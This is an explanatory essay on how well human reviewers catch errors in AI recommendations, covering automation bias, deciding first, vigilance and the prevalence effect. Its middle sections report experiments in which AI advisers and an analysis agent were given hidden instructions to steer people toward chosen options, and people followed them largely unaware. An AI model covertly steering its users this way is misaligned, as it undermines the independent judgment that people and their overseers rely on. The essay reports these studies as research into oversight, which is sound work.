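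Ziadeh and Knoche report that people depend more on AI as the number of variables in a task rises. The studies behind this finding counted four variables as low complexity and twelve as high, far fewer than a patient's 400 entries. People also rely on AI more when a case is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. A doctor is therefore more likely to defer when a patient is neither plainly well nor plainly very ill, which is where her own judgment could add the most. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also links deference to the difficulty of checking the AI's answer.

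A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A hospital that buys a more reliable system should expect fewer wrong recommendations, but it cannot expect its doctors to keep catching the same share of them.

### The catch rates side by side

| Study | Reviewers | Task | Share of advice that was wrong | Catch rate |
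|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, first experiment | 40 students with an aid | Simulated flight | About 6% of instructions | 35% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Classifying mammograms | 30% of the last 40 | At least 20%, 25% and 46%, rising with experience |
| Atman and colleagues | 20 radiology residents | Managing written breast cases | About half | At least 45% (junior) and 89% (senior) |
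| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 trial | 22 physicians given flawed advice | Diagnosing written cases | Half | Roughly 62%, estimated from average scores |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Identifying aircraft | About half | 92% and 82%, counting everyone who did not switch |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online participants | Checking emissions figures | Varied by group | Lower when flagging an error meant typing a correction |
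| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child-welfare call screeners | Deciding which reports to investigate | Some scores, through a glitch | No single rate; screeners followed wrong scores less often than right ones |

An average of these rates would be meaningless, partly because they measure different things. A radiologist had to choose the correct category to count as having caught an error, while a cadet only had to keep the first answer. The estimate for the physicians includes some who never read the advice. The errors also differed in how obvious they were, because most of the researchers chose them. A student could check an instruction against a gauge that was always right, and a senior resident could see that a risk estimate was far from what the description suggested, but the radiologists had to judge an image for themselves. A researcher could have raised any of these rates with the same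 reviewers by choosing more obvious errors.

The share of wrong advice ranged from about 6% to half, and no experiment in the table repeated the same task with the same reviewers at several error rates. Most of the tasks also involved far less information than a recommendation built from many inputs. The cadets compared three features of an aircraft, and the students watched four gauges and a map. Only the child-welfare screeners reviewed a score that software had computed from a large set of records, and they had also spoken to the person who made the report.

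## Does it help if the reviewer decides first?

The West Point cadets, who rejected most of the wrong advice they saw, had already recorded their own answers. The child-welfare screeners had heard the caller themselves. An obvious proposal is to have every reviewer decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. In the hospital, the doctor would enter "send home" or "keep in" before the software showed her its answer.

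The argument for deciding first is that a reviewer can catch a wrong recommendation only if her own judgment differs from it. Suppose the doctor, working alone, is right about 80% of discharges. If her judgment is independent of the AI's, she will disagree with about 80% of its wrong recommendations. If she simply adopts its answer for half her patients, she will disagree with only about 40%, even though she knows just as much medicine.

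One reason her judgment may drift towards the AI's is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever figure or opinion came first. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German news site, compares an AI's suggestion to the first number named in a meeting. Colleagues adjust that number and argue over details, but few start over. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, then affects how she reads the record. A doctor who has just seen "discharge" may take the note "slept most of the day" to mean the patient is resting well. If she had seen "keep in", she might have taken the same note as a sign of drowsiness.

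Cognitive forcing tries to prevent this by making her form a view first, which she can then update after seeing the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) gave early evidence that this can reduce overreliance on AI. The apartment-pricing experiments also support the idea, since seeing the model's calculation no longer put people at a disadvantage once they had written down their own estimates. The cadets' results are weaker support than they seem. Everyone in that experiment answered first, so we can't tell how much answering first contributed.

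### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing directly, using an AI system that got steadily worse. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors, though the paper describes them all as physicians. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw a visual display of each one, and classified them as normal or abnormal.

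Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers told everyone that the system had been right 96% of the time in validation tests, but they had set its answers themselves. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

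The participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. From the second block onwards they scored higher than the AI, so they filtered out some of its errors. But in those three blocks, its bad advice still left them less accurate than they would have been without the AI. The unaided baseline for this comparison comes from the answers that the second group gave before seeing the AI's, and it did not change significantly during the experiment.

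Deciding first did not prevent this. The two groups were about equally accurate over the whole experiment, but in the last block those who decided first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for the others. The AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so these are also the percentages of AI errors each group caught, and guessing at random would have caught 50%.

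The accuracy gap in the last block is uncertain. Schlicker and colleagues found a significant difference in how the two groups' accuracy changed across the four blocks, but individual scores varied widely. A rough calculation from the paper's averages and spread puts the 95% confidence interval for the last-block gap at about −2 to 27 percentage points. The experiment therefore does not establish that deciding first does harm. It does count against the method, because the last block had the most errors that a firmly held first answer could have helped reviewers catch, and no benefit appeared.

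Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable, three from each group. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed, including eight of the 24 who had decided first.

### Why people abandon a first answer

Switching to the AI's answer may have seemed sensible. Suppose a participant classifies 75% of the recordings correctly on her own and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. She would expect to disagree with the AI and be wrong on 24% of all recordings (0.96 × 0.25), and to disagree and be right on 3% (0.04 × 0.75). She would therefore expect the AI to be right in eight of every nine disagreements, so she should switch to its answer each time, and her careful first answer makes no difference to the result.

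The AI's true accuracy changed that bet completely. The table keeps the assumed 75% and treats her mistakes as unrelated to the AI's.

| Recordings | AI's correct answers | Disagreements she should expect | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| 11–20 | 6 | 4 or 5 | 33% |
| 21–30 | 5 | 5 | 25% |
| 31–40 | 0 | 7 or 8 | 0% |

From the eleventh recording on, such a participant would have done better to keep her first answer every time. The growing number of disagreements was also evidence that the system was failing. But a disagreement can equally mean that the person is wrong, and many participants seem to have concluded this. In the group that decided first, confidence in the unaided answers fell even though the answers were no less accurate, and it fell sooner than trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the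 advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

Recording first answers could help a hospital even where it does not help the individual doctor, though the experiment did not test this. The software would store both answers for every case, so the hospital could count how often they differed. A rise from three disagreements in ten cases to seven or eight would be obvious in a monthly report.

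In the study's last block, the researchers paired each sound with the image from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had broken down. They say they cannot tell how much of the result came from this mismatch rather than from the AI's wrong answers. The mismatch is probably not the whole explanation, because participants who decided first saw the same mismatched images when they gave their unaided answers, and those answers did not get significantly worse.

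Schlicker and colleagues list other limits. The blocks always came in the same order, and the AI's reliability fell quickly and never recovered, whereas a real system might fail subtly or only occasionally. Participants had a recording but could not examine the patient or check vital signs. Adjusting for work experience or self-rated skill did not change the conclusions, but 22 of the 48 participants had no professional experience, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an experienced cardiologist would do. On a ward, tiredness and time pressure would probably make the AI's failures even harder to notice.

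### When advice given second improves decisions

Being willing to change a first answer is useful when the advice is good. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt tired and slightly breathless after a walk, and the results of a heart tracing. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about what to do. After each answer, they got help from GPT-4, either as a prepared response or in a conversation, and could change it.

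Their average score rose from 47% to 65% when the patient was a white man, and from 63% to 80% when the patient was a Black woman. Much of the gain came from the first question. Only six of the 50 physicians had initially said, correctly, that the patient should take a full dose of aspirin and go to the emergency department. Another 31 wanted an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 13 would have sent the patient home with low-dose aspirin and an appointment in a week.

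So physicians who decide first do not necessarily stick to their first answer. But the trial cannot show that deciding first helped, because no group saw the advice at the start. The trial randomized which patient each physician saw, not who received AI advice, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look at the question. It also used only one case. GPT-4 received a written description of the heart tracing that identified a subtle abnormality, while the physicians had to find it on the image. Goh and colleagues think this difference is unlikely to explain the gain, since the patient's risk category was the same with or without the abnormality.

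When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the urgent stress test. A physician who had already chosen that test would have seen the AI agree with her and had no reason to reconsider. Comparing the two answers doesn't expose an error that the reviewer and the AI both make.

People who decide first can also move towards bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. The researchers designed one option in each decision to be the best. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. More than three-quarters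 of the people they misled still called them helpful. Rating the options first did not prevent this effect, but because everyone did so, the experiment cannot show whether it made the effect smaller.

### Checking an answer can strengthen a mistake

A reviewer who disagrees with the AI can investigate before choosing between the two answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied non-experts trying to judge an AI's answers this way. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

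In the first of two studies, 192 people worked on difficult questions with two possible answers. They estimated how likely each answer was, discussed the question with GPT-4, and then estimated again. The researchers had picked questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Before the conversation, half the participants also read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both answers, which was meant to counter confirmation bias. These participants were more accurate on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, but not more accurate overall. Because GPT-4 was right three times as often as it was wrong, a drop of two percentage points in accuracy on the questions it got right would cancel a gain of six points on the questions it got wrong.

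In the second study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. Some also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. A likely reason is that people who begin with an answer search for pages about it and find some that seem to support it. A doctor who opens a patient's record to confirm a discharge could easily look for, and find, entries that seem to support it.

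Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues, whose participants questioned a model in conversation and did better than both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange were less likely to answer correctly, though they may have talked longer about the questions they found hardest. Recchia and colleagues point out that some of the success could have come from a much simpler strategy of answering for oneself when one knows the answer and accepting the model's answer otherwise. People who do this contribute what they know and the model does not, and they contribute less as models improve.

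### An agent with preferences set by coin flip

All these experiments had a better and a worse answer. Professional work also involves choices between reasonable options, where an AI can pick one without making a mistake. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a trial involving this kind of choice, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. Fifty professional analysts, all experienced in causal inference (the statistics of estimating what effect something has), evaluated an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative with help from an AI agent that could write code and run the analysis. They then had to recommend expanding the service or ending it.

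The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the four choices that the analysts had to make on the way:

- measure yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost;
- compare how farms changed after joining the service, or compare farms directly with statistical adjustments;
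- estimate the effect on the farms that had joined or on the whole membership;
- count every farm equally or give large farms more weight.

Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to carry it past the board's threshold or leave it short.

For each analyst and choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, neither research experience, education nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect.

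A fifth coin flip set the agent's preference on the final recommendation. The agent's support for an option made analysts 17 percentage points more likely to recommend it, compared with 72 points for the four analytical choices, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). This weaker effect does not mean that the analysts regained control at the end, because an analyst could reject the agent's final advice and still rely on an estimate that its earlier preferences had shaped. In an exploratory analysis, those four earlier preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

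KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When the analyst did have a view and the agent opposed it, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed. This is discouraging for the idea that deciding first will solve the problem, but it is not a direct test, because the researchers did not assign analysts to form a view first or make them record one with reasons before the agent said anything.

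The analysts' later accounts showed little sign of the agent's influence. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Some may have been persuaded, and people often repeat a convincing argument without saying where they heard it. Even so, a manager reading these explanations could not have told which choices the analysts had thought through.

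Both options were defensible, so going along with the agent was not an error and there is no catch rate to calculate. An analyst with no strong view gave up little by accepting either one. The agent may even have improved the work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 minutes without. But the percentages amount to about three flawed analyses out of 50 and six out of 11, and 新智元 reports that the 11 analysts who worked without AI had chosen to do so, so the two groups may have differed in skill or care.

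Other evidence suggests that help from an agent can make work worse. In Iqbal (2026), *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, accepting that they would get less done.

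Even when the analysis contains no flaws, the cooperative's board does not get the independent judgment it thinks it is paying for. Turner (2026) warns in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgment calls its author barely considered. A reviewer who looks only for errors will miss these choices, because they are not errors. Agents also have preferences outside the experiment. Without instructions to take a side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so analysts who all use it may agree only because they share a source.

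The trial was limited to one task with invented data, and the agent had instructions to argue for one side. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, whereas someone with years of experience working with farms might have held firm views on how to measure productivity. Nearly a third had worked in data analysis for two years or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun.

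### When a first judgment is worth having

Deciding first is most promising when the reviewer has evidence that the AI did not use. A doctor can visit the patient, record whether the patient seems fit to go home, and only then open the recommendation. If the patient is confused and the AI recommends discharge, its 96% record is a poor reason to defer to it, because it had no information from the visit. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had only the recording and its display, so they had little reason to think they had information the system lacked.

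The reviewer also needs to know how often the AI is right when she disagrees with it, which she can't work out from its overall accuracy alone. A hospital could estimate this by following up a sample of disagreements. If the AI was right in eight of nine, she should usually change her answer, but if it was right in only one of three, she should usually keep hers. The hospital would have to repeat this regularly, because if the system deteriorated, an old figure would mislead her, as the 96% may have misled the participants.

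With an agent, the reviewer has to decide before each choice that shapes the result. An analyst who wrote down "expand" or "end" just before the agent gave its recommendation would have been too late, because the measure of productivity and the method of comparison had already been chosen. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the person's view first or present the best argument for each option, but their trial tested neither idea. Recchia and colleagues' first study gives some support to the second idea, but only on questions where the model was wrong.

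When a recommendation draws on many inputs, it is hard for a reviewer to form a first judgment worth recording. If the doctor has three minutes, her first answer will rest on about twenty of the 400 entries and whatever she saw at the bedside. An answer based on so little will often differ from a good AI's, and she will reasonably get used to abandoning hers. Reading an AI-written summary first could save time, but her judgment would then depend on what the AI included.

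Deciding first also fails when the record is wrong. If the doctor and the AI both rely on the misfiled potassium result, their agreement will look like confirmation. To find the mistake, she would have to order another blood test, and neither the record nor the recommendation gives her a reason to.

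## Does a reviewer's attention fail when errors are rare?

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI was wrong often enough to keep people alert. The radiologists in the mammography test saw 12 errors in 40 cases, and the heart-sound system got its last ten recordings wrong. Few hospitals would keep a system that made so many errors. Suppose a hospital buys software whose discharge recommendations are wrong 1% of the time, and a doctor signs off on a dozen a day. She will see a wrong one about once every eight working days, after approving about a hundred correct ones.

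A reviewer's attention might fade during a long session, or she might check less carefully because she has learned that errors are rare. Psychologists have studied both problems since the 1940s, mostly in tasks that didn't involve AI.

### Mackworth's clock

Norman Mackworth wanted to find out how long an airborne radar operator's shift should be. Shalev describes the test Mackworth built in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one step every second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and the observer had to report each skip. That is one movement in a hundred, the same rate as the hospital's wrong recommendations.

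Among observers who watched for one or two hours, detections fell by about a tenth after the first half hour and stayed low, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Others took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes, and their performance recovered fully. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reproduces results from three laboratories. Detections fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just over 50% within two hours in the other two.

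### Exhaustion, boredom and expectation

One explanation is that close attention uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can restore it. This would explain why a break helps. It also predicts that performance should decline more when events come faster, but the evidence for that is mixed. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled results from 138 experimental conditions. When people had to compare each light or sound with a remembered standard, their ability to detect signals hardly fell at slow rates but fell a great deal at fast ones. In some other kinds of task, a faster pace went with a slightly smaller decline.

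The rival explanation is under-stimulation, meaning that a monotonous task gives the mind too little to do, so it drifts. Mackworth had some people wait for telephone instructions during a two-hour watch. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. The call gave them no rest, so exhausted attention can't easily explain the recovery. Short interruptions, feedback on performance and stimulants such as caffeine can also slow or prevent the decline. But telling people that the job matters may not be enough. Mackworth warned another group to be on high alert while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, and the warning had no effect.

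*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports a study of 16 volunteers supervising automation at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. Their mind-wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was. If boredom were the main problem, they should have daydreamed more when the automation was very reliable, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

People may also miss signals because their expectations change, rather than because they are tired or bored. They often begin a watch expecting more signals than will come. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer signals and miss some real ones. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this explanation. According to the 2025 review, no single explanation will probably cover every case.

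The explanations matter to a hospital because they call for different remedies. Shorter sessions should help an exhausted doctor, and more varied work should help a bored one. Neither will help much if the doctor has correctly learned that the software is nearly always right.

### Two ways to miss an error

Signal detection theory can describe what has changed when a reviewer starts missing errors. Suppose each recommendation leaves the doctor with some amount of doubt. Wrong recommendations usually raise more doubt than correct ones, but some wrong ones look fine and some correct ones look odd. She therefore needs a threshold, calling a recommendation wrong if her doubt is above it and approving it otherwise.

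A reviewer may start to miss errors because she has become worse at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones (poorer discrimination). Or she may still tell them apart as well as ever but need stronger doubts before she objects (a stricter threshold).

Her hit rate and false-alarm rate help tell these apart. The hit rate is the same as her catch rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations she flags as wrong. It can be higher than the share of correct recommendations she ends up overriding, because she may recheck a flagged case and approve it.

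| The doctor's state | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 16% |
| Stricter threshold | 50% | 2% |
| Poorer discrimination | 50% | 16% |

The example assumes that her doubts follow two bell curves of equal width, one for correct recommendations and one for wrong ones. When she is fresh, the averages of the curves are two standard deviations apart and her threshold is halfway between them. If her threshold becomes stricter, it rises by one standard deviation. If she instead gets worse at telling errors from correct recommendations, the threshold stays the same but the averages are only one standard deviation apart. She misses half the errors in either case, but her false alarms fall only if her threshold rises.

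In experiments on long watches, the most consistent change is that people raise their threshold for reporting a signal. John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, concluded in 1977 that this change almost always explained at least part of the fall in detections, and often all of it. A later analysis by See and colleagues found that discrimination, the ability to tell signals from noise, commonly got worse too, but that finding is disputed. Many laboratory tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms even at the start. If their threshold then rises, hits fall but false alarms barely can, which looks the same as poorer discrimination.

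Thomson and colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. To draw out more false alarms, they gave some participants lists that included creatures without four legs. Comparing responses to the two kinds of words showed that participants' threshold for responding had risen, but their ability to tell the words apart had not changed. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier research, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with the critics on that point.

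People's attention can also lapse for a few seconds. During a lapse they report neither real signals nor false ones, so it can be mistaken for a change in threshold or discrimination. In 2022, researchers reanalysed a large set of results that had seemed to show poorer discrimination and found evidence of lapses instead.

### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they have not been watching for long. This is called the prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures for a target and varied how often it was there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

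Even trained specialists miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a test by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, described in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of the cancers in their clinical setting, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that airport screeners show the same effect, and that it has proved hard to reduce.

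People may miss an even larger share of targets when the targets are extremely rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This is a problem for anyone checking AI output, because a particular kind of error may occur only once in a thousand cases even if errors overall are fairly common.

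*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one were stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because shifts tended to be larger in small studies and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

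People also search less when they expect to find nothing. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they look at fewer objects in each picture and decide sooner that it contains no target. A doctor who behaved this way would open fewer entries before approving a discharge, so the stricter threshold and the shorter search would both make her catch fewer errors.

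The threshold shift was much larger in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that repeated confirmation of "nothing there" teaches people how rare the targets are. In two recent experiments, on spotting road hazards and on identifying cancerous blood cells, the effect disappeared when people got no feedback. A doctor rarely finds out straight away whether a discharge was right, so laboratory figures may overstate the problem for her. But immediate feedback can't be the only cause, because mammographers don't get it when they clear a patient either.

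### What happens as the AI improves

A stricter threshold can be a sensible response to rare errors. The fresh doctor from the example might want to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. The theory then gives her best threshold for each base error rate, the share of the recommendations she receives that are wrong.

| Base error rate | Best catch rate | Best false-alarm rate | Errors left per 1,000 recommendations |
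|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 79 |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 54 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 9 |

The reviewer tells correct recommendations from wrong ones equally well in every row. When only ten recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, most of her doubts are about correct ones, so she makes the fewest mistakes by approving nearly everything. Patients are still safer with the better system, because nine errors per 1,000 recommendations get through instead of 54. But she contributes very little to that safety, because she stops only one error per 1,000 recommendations, down from 46.

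Missing an error in a discharge is usually much worse than raising a false alarm. If it is 99 times worse, the reviewer's best threshold at a 1% error rate is the same one she used when half the recommendations were wrong. In 1,000 recommendations, she would catch about eight of the ten errors but also flag 157 correct recommendations, or about 19 false alarms for each error caught. Staff on a busy ward may not tolerate that for long.

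The people in Wolfe's experiment still found 70% of targets when only 1% of pictures contained one, so they did not become nearly as strict as the equal-cost calculation suggests this doctor would. Their task was probably easier, and they were looking for an object in a picture, whereas a wrong recommendation may contain nothing visibly out of place. The evidence therefore supports the inference that reviewers signing off on an AI's recommendations will catch a smaller share of its errors as it improves, but how much smaller is unknown.

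### Automation that fails at a steady rate

Experiments on automation suggest that the consistency of an automated system may matter as well as the rarity of its errors. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people worked through four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the gauges for faults, and they had to catch any fault the computer missed.

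Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, detail what is evidently one of the two experiments in the 1993 paper. It had 24 participants, and 16 faults occurred every ten minutes. For one group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of the group and nine for the other half. For the second group, the computer's reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

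All participants knew the automation could fail, but those whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer of the faults it missed than those whose automation had changing reliability. The 1993 paper reports that the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. After 40 minutes, the changing-reliability group was catching more than 80% of these faults, while the other group's rate stayed low. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

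When the computer's reliability was constant, people's detection rates did not differ significantly between those whose computer missed two faults every ten minutes and those whose computer missed seven. The prevalence effect would predict worse detection when misses were rarer. But each of these subgroups probably had only six people, and two misses in ten minutes is still far more frequent than one wrong discharge in eight days. Parasuraman and colleagues think that people quickly formed a fixed view of consistent automation, while changing reliability kept them open-minded.

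The gap also depended on having other work to do. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. A doctor who approves discharges between ward rounds and phone calls is more like the people who also had to fly the aircraft. An hour with no other duties might therefore help her catch more errors than another reminder to be careful would, though the experiment did not compare the two.

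### When each case waits for an answer

A skipped step on Mackworth's clock was gone in a second, and an observer who missed it did nothing, whereas a discharge recommendation stays on the screen until the doctor answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between watch-keeping and medical screening, where an image remains visible until the expert moves on. In 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detections do not decline over time when signals stay in view.

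The best evidence on real case-by-case work supports him. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. Two of 360 specialists had independently read each woman's images. The specialists chose their own pace and breaks, and half of the readings took 36 seconds or less.

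The specialists' cancer detection did not fall significantly over 200 consecutive cases. The share of women they sent for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th case, and their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. They had come to require stronger signs of cancer before ordering tests, but the women this spared from testing were mostly healthy. In part of the data, the two specialists read the same batch in opposite orders and both showed the same trends in speed and further tests, so an uneven mix of patients can't explain these trends.

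The lack of a significant fall does not rule out a real one. The best estimate was a 0.2% drop in the odds of detection for every five extra cases, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.6% drop to a 0.08% rise. Compounded over 200 cases, that is a drop of about 8%, with an interval from a drop of about a fifth to a rise of 3%. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find a small decline in correct detections, which fell by 5% over the first 100 cases in a session, while false alarms fell by 19%.

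Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies from real workplaces. Wartime radar operators began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes and aircraft after 45, but a later study of 16 radar operators found no decline. Airport screeners who could work for up to an hour found as many simulated weapons and other threats as colleagues who stopped after 20 minutes. The fourth was the Norwegian study. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that breast-screening specialists should choose how long to work without interruption, instead of having compulsory breaks.

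That advice concerns sessions of an hour or two, not a whole day's work. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists working shifts of more than ten hours. Major errors appeared in 2% of their reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% of earlier reports. An analysis of 2.9 million scans also linked longer shifts and heavier workloads to more major errors.

The English results do not count against the prevalence effect either. Screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of the women, so cancer was as rare in the first case of a session as in the last. If rarity made the specialists miss more cancers, it would have done so from the start, and comparing early and late cases could not reveal it.

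The specialists also had to form their own opinion of each image. A doctor reviewing an AI recommendation already has an answer on the screen, and she can approve it with one click without reading anything. That takes hardly more effort than doing nothing, as a daydreaming observer did at Mackworth's clock. She is safer than the observer because the case stays on the screen until she responds, but only if she uses the time to check it.

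### Checking the work of AI agents

Supervising an AI agent can be more like watching the clock, because the agent keeps acting while the person looks on. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can properly review them. They also argue that supervisors slowly lose the skills they need, because the agent now does the work that kept them in practice. This could harm a reviewer over months even if her attention holds up over an afternoon. The paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

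*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people who used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a visible fault that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a hidden fault that the check missed in the other two. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

Participants improved during the session, fixing 28% of the hidden faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. In between, they saw how their first three solutions turned out, which may have made them more careful, though practice could also have helped. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they left a hidden fault unfixed. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks when they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes when they did not.

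Overall, people who had already met a visible failure did about as well on hidden faults as people who had not (40% against 39%). But when the hidden fault came in the next task after the visible failure, they fixed 12 out of 24, compared with 1 out of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, though the group that had a correct task in between included only six people. If the result holds up, a visible failure makes people more careful for only a short time. The doctor whose software is wrong 1% of the time would usually have approved dozens of correct discharges since the last error she noticed.

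## What do repeated alerts and approval requests do to a reviewer?

Software can interrupt a reviewer to warn her of a possible error. If a patient's record shows failing kidneys and a drug that the kidneys clear, a warning can appear on the doctor's screen before she approves the discharge. But software also raises warnings that need no action, and people who see many of those may respond less to later warnings. This is called alarm fatigue, and hospitals dealt with it for years before anyone had to approve an AI agent's actions.

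### Alarms in intensive care

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

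Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems against the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heart signal was too weak in most of the monitor's channels, set off 45% of all the alarms. Even without that patient, at least 79% of the alarms were false.

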